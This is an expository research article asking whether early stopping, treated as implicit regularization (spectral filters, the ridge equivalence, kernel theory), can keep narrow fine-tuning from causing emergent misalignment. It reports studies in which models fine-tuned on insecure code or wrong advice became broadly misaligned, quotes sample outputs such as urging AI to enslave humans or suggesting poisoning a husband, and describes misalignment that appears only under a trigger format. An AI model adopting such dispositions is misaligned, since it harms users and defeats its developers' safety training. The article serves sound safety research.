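# Early stopping as implicit regularization against unwanted behavioural generalization

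## Early stopping, narrow fine-tuning and the argument that links them

Early stopping means ending a model's training before the loss reaches its minimum. It is an old technique, usually used to keep a network from memorising its training examples. Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task, such as writing code with security holes, can also change its behaviour on unrelated subjects, and researchers have recently proposed that stopping early might teach the task without this wider change. The theory behind the proposal treats a short run as a case of implicit regularization, which is a preference for some solutions over others that comes from the training procedure rather than from a penalty term in the loss.

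### What happens in a fine-tuning run

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights θ, usually billions of numbers. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, then train it further into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Fine-tuning trains that finished model a little more on a much smaller set of examples, each with a prompt x and a demonstration answer y*.

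The loss is a number that measures how badly the model currently predicts the demonstrations. For one example, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, write it in this form:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{j} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_j \mid x, y^*_{<j})$$

Here π_θ is the probability the model gives to the j-th token of the demonstration, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token predicted with certainty adds nothing to the loss, one at probability 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one at probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The formula includes only prompts from the fine-tuning data, so the loss would be the same even if the model answered every other question differently from before.

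In one fine-tuning step, the training program takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient of their average loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and moves the weights a small distance the other way:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \nabla L(\theta_k)$$

Early stopping limits the training time t, which is the step size η (also called the learning rate) multiplied by the number of steps. Halving η and doubling the number of steps leaves t unchanged and, if the steps are small, gives roughly the same weights.

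These runs can be very short. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained models on 5,400 coding examples in batches of 128, so one pass through the data took 43 steps. They held back another 600 examples for validation. Every five steps they saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model from partway through training. With saved checkpoints, a developer can let the run finish and then go back to an earlier version, rather than having to decide during training when to stop.

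Many experiments on narrow fine-tuning, including this one, use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead of training all of the weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and changes the layer's output from W₀x to W₀x + BAx, up to a constant scale on the second term. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k. The rank r, which is much smaller than d or k, sets the capacity of the change. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a rank of 32 means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the original model. The small matrices also reduce the size of checkpoints. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut a saved copy from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

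A low-rank update can still have a broad effect, because the layer adds BAx to its output for every input, whatever the topic of the prompt.

### How developers ordinarily use early stopping

Early stopping is usually used to prevent overfitting, which Prechelt's *Early Stopping* describes as the point in training where error on the training set keeps falling while error on unseen examples starts to rise. The basic method splits the data into a training set and a validation set, for instance two to one. It trains the model only on the first and measures error on the second every few epochs (passes through the data). Training stops as soon as the validation error is higher than at the previous check, and the weights from that previous check are kept.

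Real validation curves are messier than this recipe assumes. One of Prechelt's curves has 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400, and the lowest is at epoch 205. Training that network to epoch 400 instead of stopping shortly after epoch 45 took about seven times as long and improved the validation error by only 1.1%. Over 1,296 runs on small networks, slower stopping rules improved generalization by about 4% but took about four times as long. Stopping at roughly the right time was good enough in these experiments, but it may not be for other uses of early stopping.

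Commercial fine-tuning of language models uses the same rule. Together AI's *Early stopping*, a documentation page for its fine-tuning service, describes a setting that ends a run once the validation loss levels off and returns the best checkpoint saved by then. The customer has to supply the validation file.

All of this assumes, as Prechelt states openly, that error on the validation set will be similar to error in real use. If a model is fine-tuned to write insecure code, the validation set consists of a few hundred more pieces of insecure code, and validation loss falls as the model gets better at writing it. The stopping rule then gives no reason to halt, even if the model's answers to unrelated questions have changed.

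### The insecure-code experiment

This worry has some basis in experiment. In February 2025, Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and colleagues reported the results of fine-tuning GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on insecure code. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the data consisted of 6,000 pairs, each with an ordinary coding request, such as writing a function that copies a file, and an answer containing a security vulnerability. No label marked the code as insecure.

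The fine-tuned model produced insecure code over 80% of the time, while the original GPT-4o rarely did, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release for the version of the study in *Nature*. Its behaviour also changed outside coding. It replied to a request for philosophical thoughts by saying that AI should enslave humans. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze. Betley and colleagues named this phenomenon emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow signal, meaning data from a single domain.

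The headline rate of 20% comes from eight questions that, as Schreiber and Goldstein point out, the team selected afterwards because they drew interesting behaviour. On the 48 questions that the team had registered in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is a better guide to how often a probing question gets a malicious answer. Both rates are far above that of the original GPT-4o, which almost never gave one.

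As a control, Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned on secure code, and the misalignment did not appear. The misalignment therefore depended on the content of the answers, not on further training on code alone. Later work casts slight doubt on this control. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the comparison on two OpenAI models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models, using Betley's eight questions and GPT-4o as the judge. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is more aligned.

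| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Qwen3 lost 11 points after fine-tuning on harmless code and 32 after fine-tuning on insecure code, so only the 21-point difference can be attributed to the code's insecurity. Schreiber and Goldstein make this comparison part of their definition, so a model counts as emergently misaligned only if it is significantly worse than the same model fine-tuned on secure code.

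Fine-tuning on data other than code can also cause broad misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, in OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), generated 6,000 user questions in each of eight other domains, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to each. Models fine-tuned on incorrect answers from any one of these domains became broadly misaligned, while those fine-tuned on correct answers did not. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained to give bad car advice was asked for quick ways to get money, and its list began with robbing a bank.

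### Overfitting, forgetting and off-domain change

This kind of generalization differs from overfitting, the problem early stopping is normally used to prevent. An overfitted model does worse on new prompts from the same domain. It might memorise its 5,400 coding answers, for example, and do badly on the next request. Betley's model did well on new coding requests, in the sense that it wrote the insecure code it was trained to write. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared training loss on narrow data with misalignment elsewhere, across several models and datasets, and found that in most cases misalignment rose as the loss fell.

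Forgetting is the loss of what a model learned in earlier training. Joshi and colleagues measure it as the change in average accuracy over a set of older abilities, such as mathematics, general knowledge and refusal of harmful prompts. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools, once with a high learning rate and large batches and once with gentler settings. The first run scored 1.03 percentage points higher on the new task but 9.27 points lower on the older abilities, so a developer who chose between the two by new-task score would have picked the model that had forgotten more.

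Off-domain change is a change in behaviour on prompts unlike any in the fine-tuning data. The kind discussed here is a new disposition, which can appear while the model's abilities stay more or less intact. After Costa and Vicente fine-tuned models on insecure code, GPT-4.1's alignment score fell by more than half, but none of the four model families showed a statistically detectable loss on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They used only 228 questions, so they could have missed a loss of a couple of points.

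The line between forgetting and off-domain change is disputed, because good behaviour also comes from earlier training. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the insecure-code model has lost its trained restraint and moved back towards the underlying text predictor, rather than turned evil. Zhang and colleagues also think that emergent misalignment may be entangled with forgetting. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with stronger initial alignment lost more of it (a correlation of −0.60), which fits that reading.

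An experiment by Wang and colleagues counts against the idea that fine-tuning simply erases safety training. They used a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, a version that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version, though it had little safety training to forget. The result isn't conclusive, because the helpful-only model had still learned to be a helpful assistant and may have forgotten that. But erasure alone also makes it hard to explain how quickly the damage reverses. OpenAI brought a model fine-tuned on insecure code back to 0% misalignment with 30 steps on 120 examples of secure code, which is very little data for relearning a whole set of values. It looks more as if the model could still behave well and some other behaviour had become dominant.

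Early stopping helps only if the model learns the task before its disposition changes, whether that change is gaining a bad disposition or losing a good one.

### The argument

The argument for early stopping as a remedy is that a model learns the fine-tuning task before it acquires an unwanted broad trait, because gradient descent fits some patterns, or directions, in the data faster than others. A broad trait is a disposition, such as deceptiveness, that shows across unrelated prompts. If such a trait is among the slow patterns, the model will have learned the task but not the trait for part of the run, and a developer can stop training during that period. The argument needs four premises.

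1. Stopping early acts like a penalty that suppresses slowly learned directions. In linear models the penalty closely resembles ridge regression, which adds a charge for large weights to the loss. The premise would be false if a shorter run held back fast and slow directions in equal proportion.
2. Fine-tuning a language model is close enough to the models for which mathematicians have proved this. It is not, if the network's internal representations change so much during the run that no direction keeps a speed of its own.
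3. The task lies in fast directions and the broad trait in slow ones. Experiments in which models master the task before they become misaligned speak for this; a trait that arrives together with the task, or ahead of it, would refute it.
4. Someone can tell when to stop. This fails if the trait is present but the test prompts do not bring it out, as when Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mix of 90% insecure code and 10% benign chat and got misaligned answers to under 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 25% once an added instruction asked for answers in the form of a Python string.

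Some invented numbers show how much the argument depends on the third premise. Suppose the model closes the gap to full mastery of the task at a rate of 1 per unit of training time, and to the full trait at a rate of 0.05. At t = 3 it has learned 95% of the task and 14% of the trait. At t = 60 the task is complete and the trait has reached 95%, so there is a wide window in which to stop. If the rates are equal, there is no window, and a shorter run gives less of both. If the rates are swapped, early stopping favours the unwanted trait, because at t = 3 the model has learned 95% of the trait and 14% of the task.

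## Why stopping early acts like a penalty in linear and kernel models

Mathematicians have proved the first premise, that a short run suppresses slowly learned directions, for models whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features. Linear regression is the simplest of these. Each training example has a list of features x and a target number y, and the model predicts x·β, where β is the list of weights. With the n examples stacked as the rows of a matrix X, the least-squares loss is half the average squared error:

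$$L(\beta) = \frac{1}{2n}\|y - X\beta\|^2$$

For linear regression with squared error, there is an exact formula for what stopping early does, although language models are not linear regressions and are trained with a different loss.

### Each direction has its own speed

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, which makes the algebra easier. The weights start at zero and move against the gradient:

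$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{1}{n}X^\top(y - X\beta)$$

The matrix XᵀX/n records how the features vary together across the training data, and its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the space of weights. The eigenvalue s of an eigenvector v is the average of (x·v)² over the training examples. It is large if a small move along v changes the predictions on the training data a lot. Write b for the position of the weights along v, and b* for their position in the least-squares solution β*. Since Xᵀy = XᵀXβ*, the equation splits into a separate one for each eigendirection, which has a simple solution:

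$$\frac{db}{dt} = s\,(b^* - b), \qquad b(t) = \left(1 - e^{-st}\right) b^*$$

After gradient flow has run for time t, the component along an eigendirection with eigenvalue s has reached a fraction 1 − exp(−st) of its final value. Statisticians call this fraction, as a function of s, a spectral filter.

For two directions with eigenvalues 10 and 0.5, the model has fitted 95% of the fast one and 14% of the slow one at t = 0.3. By t = 4 it has fitted about 100% and 86%, so most of the difference has disappeared. The eigenvalues have the same 20 to 1 ratio as those for the invented task and trait in the previous section.

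The usefulness of stopping depends on that ratio. Suppose a developer always stops when the fast direction is 95% complete:

| Fast eigenvalue divided by slow | Slow direction fitted by then |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |

A ratio of 2 gives almost no protection. Even a large ratio gives only partial protection, because every direction with a positive eigenvalue starts to move as soon as training begins.

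These figures are also fractions of a final value, which may be large. If the final value along the slow direction is 20 times that along the fast one, the weights start moving at the same speed in both directions, and by t = 0.3 they have moved almost three times as far along the slow one. A trait that is only 14% learned can therefore still be large.

### The match with ridge regression

The charge that ridge regression adds to the loss is (λ/2)‖β‖². At the minimum, the pull of the data along each eigendirection balances the pull of the penalty, s(b* − b) = λb, so

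$$b = \frac{s}{s + \lambda}\, b^*$$

This is a spectral filter too, and it also holds back the directions with small eigenvalues. If λ = 1/t, it becomes st/(1 + st), so both filters depend only on the product st:

| st | Early stopping | Ridge with λ = 1/t |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | 14% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 33% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 2 | 86% | 67% |
| 3 | 95% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 91% |

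For small st, both fractions are close to st, and for very large st, both approach 100%. In between, early stopping fits more than ridge, and the gap is widest near st = 2.5, at about 20 percentage points. The unfitted fraction shrinks as exp(−st) under gradient flow, but only as 1/(1 + st) under ridge. For t = 0.3, the matching ridge penalty is 3.33, and ridge fits 75% of the component with eigenvalue 10 and 13% of the component with eigenvalue 0.5.

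*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2019) points out that no choice of λ makes the two filters coincide at every eigenvalue. The difference favours early stopping for separating task from trait. To fit 95% of the direction with eigenvalue 10, ridge needs a penalty of about 0.53, which also fits 49% of the direction with eigenvalue 0.5. Gradient flow stopped at the same 95% fits only 14% of that second direction.

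The method predates its use in machine learning. Landweber iteration is gradient descent on a least-squares problem. Applied mathematicians used it for inverse problems, such as recovering a sharp image from a blurred one, where directions with small eigenvalues magnify measurement noise. Ali and colleagues trace the study of stopping it early to a 1974 paper by Otto Neall Strand, and the use of early stopping in neural networks to Morgan and Bourlard in 1989. Friedman and Popescu noticed the resemblance between early stopping and ridge regression in simulations in 2004.

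### The exact penalty

A stopped run is not exactly ridge regression, but it is exactly some penalized regression. Ali and colleagues proved that the weights at time t minimise the least-squares loss plus a quadratic penalty with a different strength along each eigendirection:

$$q(s) = \frac{s}{e^{st} - 1}$$

At t = 0.3, the penalty strength q(s) is 0.52 for the eigenvalue 10 and 3.09 for the eigenvalue 0.5, while ridge applies 1/t = 3.33 to both. By t = 4, q(s) is practically zero for the eigenvalue 10 and 0.08 for the eigenvalue 0.5. As s approaches zero, q(s) approaches 1/t, so early stopping penalizes the slowest directions about as strongly as ridge does and faster directions less.

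Real training takes finite steps, and the learning rate usually changes during the run. Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, extended the result to any learning-rate schedule. After T steps with learning rates η₁ to η_T, the unfitted fraction of an eigendirection is

$$\Phi(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{T}(1 - \eta_i s)$$

and the stopped weights solve a generalized ridge problem, meaning one with its own penalty for each direction, of strength sΦ/(1 − Φ). (If several solutions exist, the stopped run finds the smallest.) The theorem needs no assumption about the data or the noise, only a start from zero and a technical condition that Φ is not exactly 1 along any direction with a positive eigenvalue.

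When the steps are small, Φ is close to exp(−st), where t, the total training time, is the sum of the learning rates. The order of the steps therefore makes no difference. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, the checkpoint at the halfway step already has 75% of the run's training time, and later checkpoints differ from it less than their step numbers suggest. If the rate decays exponentially, the total training time stays finite however long the run lasts, so the schedule itself has the effect of stopping early. On features from two standard image datasets with simulated targets, Sonthalia and colleagues found that the best stopping step varied considerably across six schedules.

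Large steps can reverse the effect. If ηs = 1.5, a single step fits the direction to 150%, which corresponds to a negative penalty, a reward for large weights. This overshoot happens first along the directions with the largest eigenvalues, so a very high learning rate can exaggerate the patterns the model learns fastest.

The effect of stopping early also depends on the optimizer. Momentum, which adds a share γ of each step to the next, keeps the filter's form but speeds up training. Allerbo (2023), in *Fast Robust Kernel Regression through Sign Gradient Descent with Early Stopping*, shows that it replaces t by t/(1 − γ), so a run with γ = 0.9 is in effect ten times as long. Other methods change the penalty itself. Sign gradient descent moves every coefficient by the same amount at each step, however small its gradient, and Allerbo finds that stopping it early resembles a penalty on the largest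 coefficient instead of the sum of squares. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, also rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. The correspondence with ridge is a result about plain gradient descent, so developers who fine-tune with Adam can't assume that it holds unchanged.

### What stopping does to prediction error

The usual reason for any of this is noise in the targets. Suppose y equals Xβ₀, for some true weights β₀, plus random noise of variance σ². The risk is the expected squared distance between the fitted weights and the true ones, and for gradient flow it is a sum over eigendirections:

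$$\text{Risk}(t) = \sum_i \left[ (v_i \cdot \beta_0)^2\, e^{-2ts_i} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\, \frac{(1 - e^{-ts_i})^2}{s_i} \right]$$

The left-hand term inside the brackets is the part of the true pattern that the model has not yet learned, which shrinks during training. The right-hand term is the noise the model has absorbed, which grows. Because of the division by s, absorbed noise adds the most error in the slow directions, so it is better to stop training after the model has learned the fast ones.

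Ali and colleagues showed that the risk of early stopping at time t is at most 1.6862 times the risk of ridge regression at λ = 1/t. This follows because the unlearned fraction exp(−x) never exceeds ridge's 1/(1 + x), and the learned fraction 1 − exp(−x) never exceeds 1.2985 times ridge's x/(1 + x). Squaring 1.2985 gives the constant. The bound holds at every stopping time, for any features and any true weights. If the true weights are equally likely to point in any direction, and each method uses its own best setting, the ratio of average risks lies between 1 and 1.2147. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the ratio was 1.0036.

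For prediction on new inputs, Ali and colleagues could prove the 1.6862 bound only as an average over true weights of that kind. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) removed this restriction, but their result requires some assumptions about the distribution of the features, and its constant may be larger than 1.69. They also found that well-stopped gradient descent is always at most a constant factor worse than ridge, while even the best-tuned ridge regression improves more slowly than gradient descent as the sample grows on some problems where the true pattern lies overwhelmingly in directions with large eigenvalues. Ridge cannot fit those directions fully without shrinking the others less, which also explains the 49% in the example above.

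In *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, Stark and Steinberger (2025) find instead that the best-stopped run does worse than the best-tuned ridge regression in all but trivial cases. They assume that the true weights have no preferred direction, which makes an equal penalty on all directions ideal, so their result doesn't conflict with that of Wu and colleagues. The argument about narrow fine-tuning assumes a task that lies in the fast directions, which is closer to the problems where Wu and colleagues found an advantage for early stopping.

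When the ridge penalty is at or above its best value, adding early stopping does not help, because the average error falls throughout training. Stark and Steinberger, and independently Sonthalia and colleagues, reached this result.

### Kernels, and rules for when to stop

A linear model can first turn each input x into a fixed list of features φ(x), which may be infinitely long. The kernel is the dot product of two such lists, k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′), and it measures how much training on one input changes the output on another. A gradient step on the example x′ changes the prediction at x by the learning rate times the error at x′ times k(x, x′).

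The eigendirections are the eigenvectors of the n-by-n matrix of kernel values for all pairs of training inputs, divided by n. Each eigenvector is a pattern of outputs across the training set. By time t, gradient flow has fitted a pattern with eigenvalue s to the fraction 1 − exp(−st), as before. For example, if two training prompts each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.9 with each other, the pattern in which both outputs move together has eigenvalue 0.95, and the pattern in which they move in opposite directions has eigenvalue 0.05. The model therefore learns what the two answers have in common 19 times as fast as it learns how they differ.

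The match with ridge still holds after this change. Allerbo proved that at λ = 1/t, the summed squared gap between the two methods' predictions on the training inputs is at most 4.15% of the summed squared targets. This figure is the square of the gap between the filters, which is roughly 20 percentage points. A bound of the same size holds on average for new inputs, given further assumptions about the function that produced the targets.

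If early stopping is a penalty, choosing when to stop is choosing how strong to make it. The ordinary method holds back validation data. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, derived a rule that needs none, because it reads the stopping time off the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. Let t be the running sum of step sizes, and define

$$N(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(1,\, t s_i)$$

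This is roughly the number of patterns the model has fitted so far, since a pattern with a large eigenvalue soon counts as 1 and a slow one counts as a small fraction. After some rearrangement, their rule is to stop at the last step before

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{N(t)}{n} > \frac{1}{4e^2\, t}$$

The left side tracks the noise the model has absorbed, and the right side is proportional to an upper bound on how much of the true function the model could still be missing. The error bound keeps falling until the two sides cross, and well after that the absorbed noise dominates.

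Raskutti and colleagues proved that this rule is minimax-optimal for two families of kernels, so no method could improve its worst-case error by more than a constant factor. One family corresponds to Sobolev spaces, which contain functions with a given number of derivatives. With a single derivative, the squared error is proportional to n^(−2/3), so eight times as much data cuts it to a quarter. The other family has finite rank, such as polynomials of a fixed degree, and its error is proportional to σ²m/n for rank m. In simulations with up to 300 points, the rule also did better than holding out half the data once there were more than about 50 points.

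This stopping rule requires the user to know or estimate the noise level. Averyanov and Celisse (2020), in *Early stopping and polynomial smoothing in regression with reproducing kernels*, object that the user also needs a bound on the size of the true function, measured in the kernel's norm. Their alternative stops when the training error has fallen to about the level of the noise, because any further improvement probably comes from fitting noise. It reaches the same kind of optimality for Sobolev and finite-rank kernels, but it still depends on the noise level, which they propose to estimate from the data.

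### Starting from a pretrained model

Fine-tuning doesn't start from zero. It starts from the pretrained weights θ₀, and this changes what the penalty measures. In the linear model, with b₀ as the starting position along an eigendirection,

$$b(t) = b_0 + \left(1 - e^{-st}\right)(b^* - b_0)$$

which is the earlier formula applied to the change in the weights instead of the weights themselves. The implied penalty is thus on distance from the starting model. A short fine-tuning run doesn't favour small weights. It favours weights close to those the developers already had, and this is what makes early stopping attractive as a way to preserve a model's character. Directions with an eigenvalue of zero, along which the training data give no information, stay at their pretrained values however long the run lasts.

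The fine-tuning loss is a sum of negative log probabilities, so results for squared error don't apply to it directly. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, cover any loss f that is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and smooth, provided the learning rate η is small enough. After T steps, for every other setting z of the weights,

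$$f(\theta_T) \le f(z) + \frac{1}{2\eta T}\left(\|\theta_0 - z\|^2 - \|\theta_T - z\|^2\right)$$

The stopped model can thus have a much higher loss than z only if z is far from the starting point. From this inequality they derive a two-sided comparison with an explicit distance penalty of strength λ = 1/(ηT):

$$\min_z \left[f(z) + \tfrac{\lambda}{4}\|z - \theta_0\|^2\right] \le f(\theta_T) + \tfrac{\lambda}{4}\|\theta_T - \theta_0\|^2 \le \min_z \left[f(z) + \lambda\|z - \theta_0\|^2\right]$$

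For the stopped weights, the loss plus a quarter of the penalty is at most the minimum, over all weights, of the loss plus the full penalty.

This inequality is much coarser than the least-squares result, because it allows a factor of four and doesn't identify which directions early stopping has held back. Wu and colleagues cite a sharper comparison for smooth convex losses, in which the weights from early stopping and from a squared-norm penalty differ in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415 and in direction by at most 45 degrees. That is still a large angle for judging whether a particular trait has been kept out, so for log losses the theory supports the general idea of a distance penalty better than it supports the percentages in the eigenvalue example.

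Training with a log loss also often has no natural end. A linear classifier that can label every training example correctly can always lower its loss further by scaling up its weights, so they grow without limit. In this setting, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) found in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that stopping at the right time brings a classifier's expected log loss on new data close to the best achievable. If the classifier is trained to convergence, that loss goes to infinity because its predictions, including the wrong ones, become ever more confident.

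For language models, even exact results of this kind would concern only the distance between weights. Moving the weights the same distance can change behaviour trivially in one direction and seriously in another, which is one reason some developers penalize changes in output probabilities instead.

### Noise and unfamiliar prompts

The filter formulas are algebra, so they hold whether or not the targets are noisy, but the theorems that justify stopping early rely on noise. If σ is zero, the risk formula contains only the unlearned part of the true pattern, which shrinks for as long as training continues. The rule of Raskutti and colleagues then never stops training, and the stopping time that Sonthalia and colleagues estimate goes to infinity. An unwanted trait isn't noise in this sense. Every answer in Betley's data contained insecure code, so a model that learned to write insecure code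 was learning a real pattern in its training set.

Most of these theorems also assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. *Spectral Algorithms under Covariate Shift* (2025) relaxes this assumption. It proves that spectral filters keep their optimal error rates when the two distributions differ, provided there is a fixed limit on how many times more common any kind of input is in testing than in training. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) proves fast rates without that limit for kernels with certain favourable properties. A dataset of only coding requests contains practically no requests for philosophical thoughts or marital advice, so no such limit holds in just the cases where emergent misalignment appeared.

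Sonthalia and colleagues give exact error formulas for any test distribution, but these still measure error against the function that best explains the training targets. On prompts from other domains, the developer instead judges the model against the original model's answers.

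## How a narrow training signal reaches prompts outside its domain

If a model's kernel is fixed, training changes its output on a new prompt only through its errors on the training prompts. This gives an exact formula for how its output changes on prompts outside the training domain.

### The formula

Let f(x) be a single number, for example a score for how strongly the model leans towards a harmful answer to the prompt x. The residual r(t) lists the gaps between the targets and the model's current outputs on the n training prompts X. As before, K is the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between training prompts, divided by n. K(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and each training prompt, also divided by n. Under gradient flow on the squared error,

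$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt} = K(x,X)\, r(t)$$

On the training prompts themselves the same rule gives dr/dt = −Kr, so the residual shrinks as r(t) = exp(−Kt) r, where r is the residual at the start. Adding up the changes from time 0 to t gives

$$f_t(x) - f_0(x) = K(x,X)\,K^{-1}\left(I - e^{-Kt}\right) r$$

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, derived this formula for neural networks. They replaced the network with its first-order approximation around the starting weights, f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(θ − θ₀). This is a linear model whose features are the gradients of the output with respect to the weights, so the kernel of two prompts is the dot product of their gradients. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) introduced this kernel and showed that it stays constant during training if the network is infinitely wide. In real networks, the kernel changes.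 When Lee and colleagues trained small networks on 128 images of digits for about 131,000 steps, the change was roughly inversely proportional to the network's width.

*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same approximation to fine-tuning, with the pretrained weights as the starting point. The second premise of the argument for early stopping is that large models stay close enough to those weights for the approximation to hold, and the formula is accurate only to the extent that they do.

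The formula is easier to read one eigendirection at a time. If uᵢ is an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue sᵢ,

$$f_t(x) - f_0(x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\left(1 - e^{-s_i t}\right)(u_i \cdot r), \qquad w_i(x) = \frac{K(x,X)\,u_i}{s_i}$$

The factor in the middle is the spectral filter. The weight wᵢ(x) is how much the output on x changes once the model has fitted one unit of pattern i, and it doesn't depend on time. The output on an outside prompt therefore changes only as fast as the model fits the training patterns that carry over to that prompt. Early stopping can separate a task from a broad trait only if the two depend on different mixes of those patterns.

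For small t, exp(−Kt) is about I − Kt, and the change is about

$$f_t(x) - f_0(x) \approx t\,K(x,X)\,r$$

Linear theory therefore predicts that training on code changes the model's output on a non-code prompt x from the first step, unless the errors on the training prompts, weighted by their kernel values with x, cancel.

That conclusion depends on the kernel staying fixed. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that the gradients of an unrelated task, such as solving maths problems, can at first be almost perpendicular to the directions in weight space along which a small move damages a model's safety. On this account, curvature then bends the path of training into those directions. In the formula, K(x, X)r would start near zero and grow because the kernel changes. If safety damage usually happens this way, early stopping is more likely to work than linear theory suggests, since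 the first steps do almost no harm. But the argument concerns unrelated tasks, and writing insecure code is probably related to giving harmful advice.

### Two illustrations with squared error

Two invented examples show when stopping helps. They illustrate the formula and are not estimates for any real model.

**Example A.** Every training prompt has the features (a, b). The first is something that all prompts to an assistant have in common, and the second is specific to code. Outside prompts have the features (a, 0). The kernel value between two training prompts is a² + b², and between an outside prompt and a training prompt it is a², so at every moment

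$$\frac{\text{outside change}}{\text{in-domain change}} = \frac{a^2}{a^2 + b^2}$$

With a = 1 and b = 2 the ratio is 0.2, and with a = 2 and b = 1 it is 0.8. The ratio doesn't depend on training time, so early stopping here shrinks both changes in the same proportion. Stopping when the model has made half its in-domain change also halves the outside change, and a developer would get the same model by training to the end and then moving the weights halfway back.

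The code feature b limits the spread only because all the training prompts have it. Suppose instead that each of n examples has the common feature a and a private feature of size b that no other example has. If the examples start with equal errors, the ratio becomes a²/(a² + b²/n). For 5,400 examples with a = 0.1 and b = 1, the ratio is 0.98, even though the private feature is ten times as large as the common one. Details unique to individual answers therefore do almost nothing to keep the change inside the domain. To limit the spread, the training prompts need to share a feature that the outside prompt lacks.

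**Example B.** Suppose the training data contain two patterns, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, and the task follows one while the outside behaviour follows the other. As with the invented rates for task and trait at the start, stopping at t = 3 helps if the outside behaviour follows the slow pattern, which is then 26% complete, and hurts if it follows the fast one. If it follows the fast one, the outside change is complete by the time the task reaches 95%, at t = 30, and any shorter run gives a worse ratio of task to trait.

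There is also a case in which longer training repairs the outside behaviour. Suppose the common feature and the code feature usually occur together in the training data but not always, and the targets depend on the code feature alone. Let each feature have an average square of 0.55 and let their average product be 0.45, which again gives eigenvalues of 1 and 0.1. Gradient descent at first raises the weights on both features, because they mostly appear together, and later brings the weight on the common feature back to zero. On an outside prompt with features (1, 0), the output is

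$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^{-0.1t} - e^{-t}\right)$$

The change on prompts outside the domain rises to 0.35 at about t = 2.6 and falls to 0.02 by t = 30. A training prompt with both features reaches 95% of its target at t = 3, so stopping then would leave the outside change near its peak. A dataset that mixes the narrow task with ordinary conversation might behave like this, because the conversations give examples of the common feature without the trained behaviour.

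### What changes with a log loss

Language model training minimizes cross-entropy, the negative log probability of the target answer, instead of squared error. For a choice between a good and a bad answer, let f(x) be the logit (log-odds) of the bad answer, so that its current probability is p = 1/(1 + exp(−f)). The rule for an outside prompt stays the same except that the residual is now y − p, where y is 1 if the target is the bad answer and 0 if it is the good one.

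With a full vocabulary of tokens there is a matching formula for one training step, due to Ren and Sutherland. As *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets it out, a step on prompt x with answer y changes the log probabilities at another prompt x′ by about

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x',x)\, G(x,y)$$

G is the difference between the model's probabilities and the one-hot vector for the demonstrated token. K determines how that difference changes the logits at x′, and A converts the change in logits into a change in log probabilities. The formula applies directly only to the first token of an answer, because every later token also depends on the answer so far.

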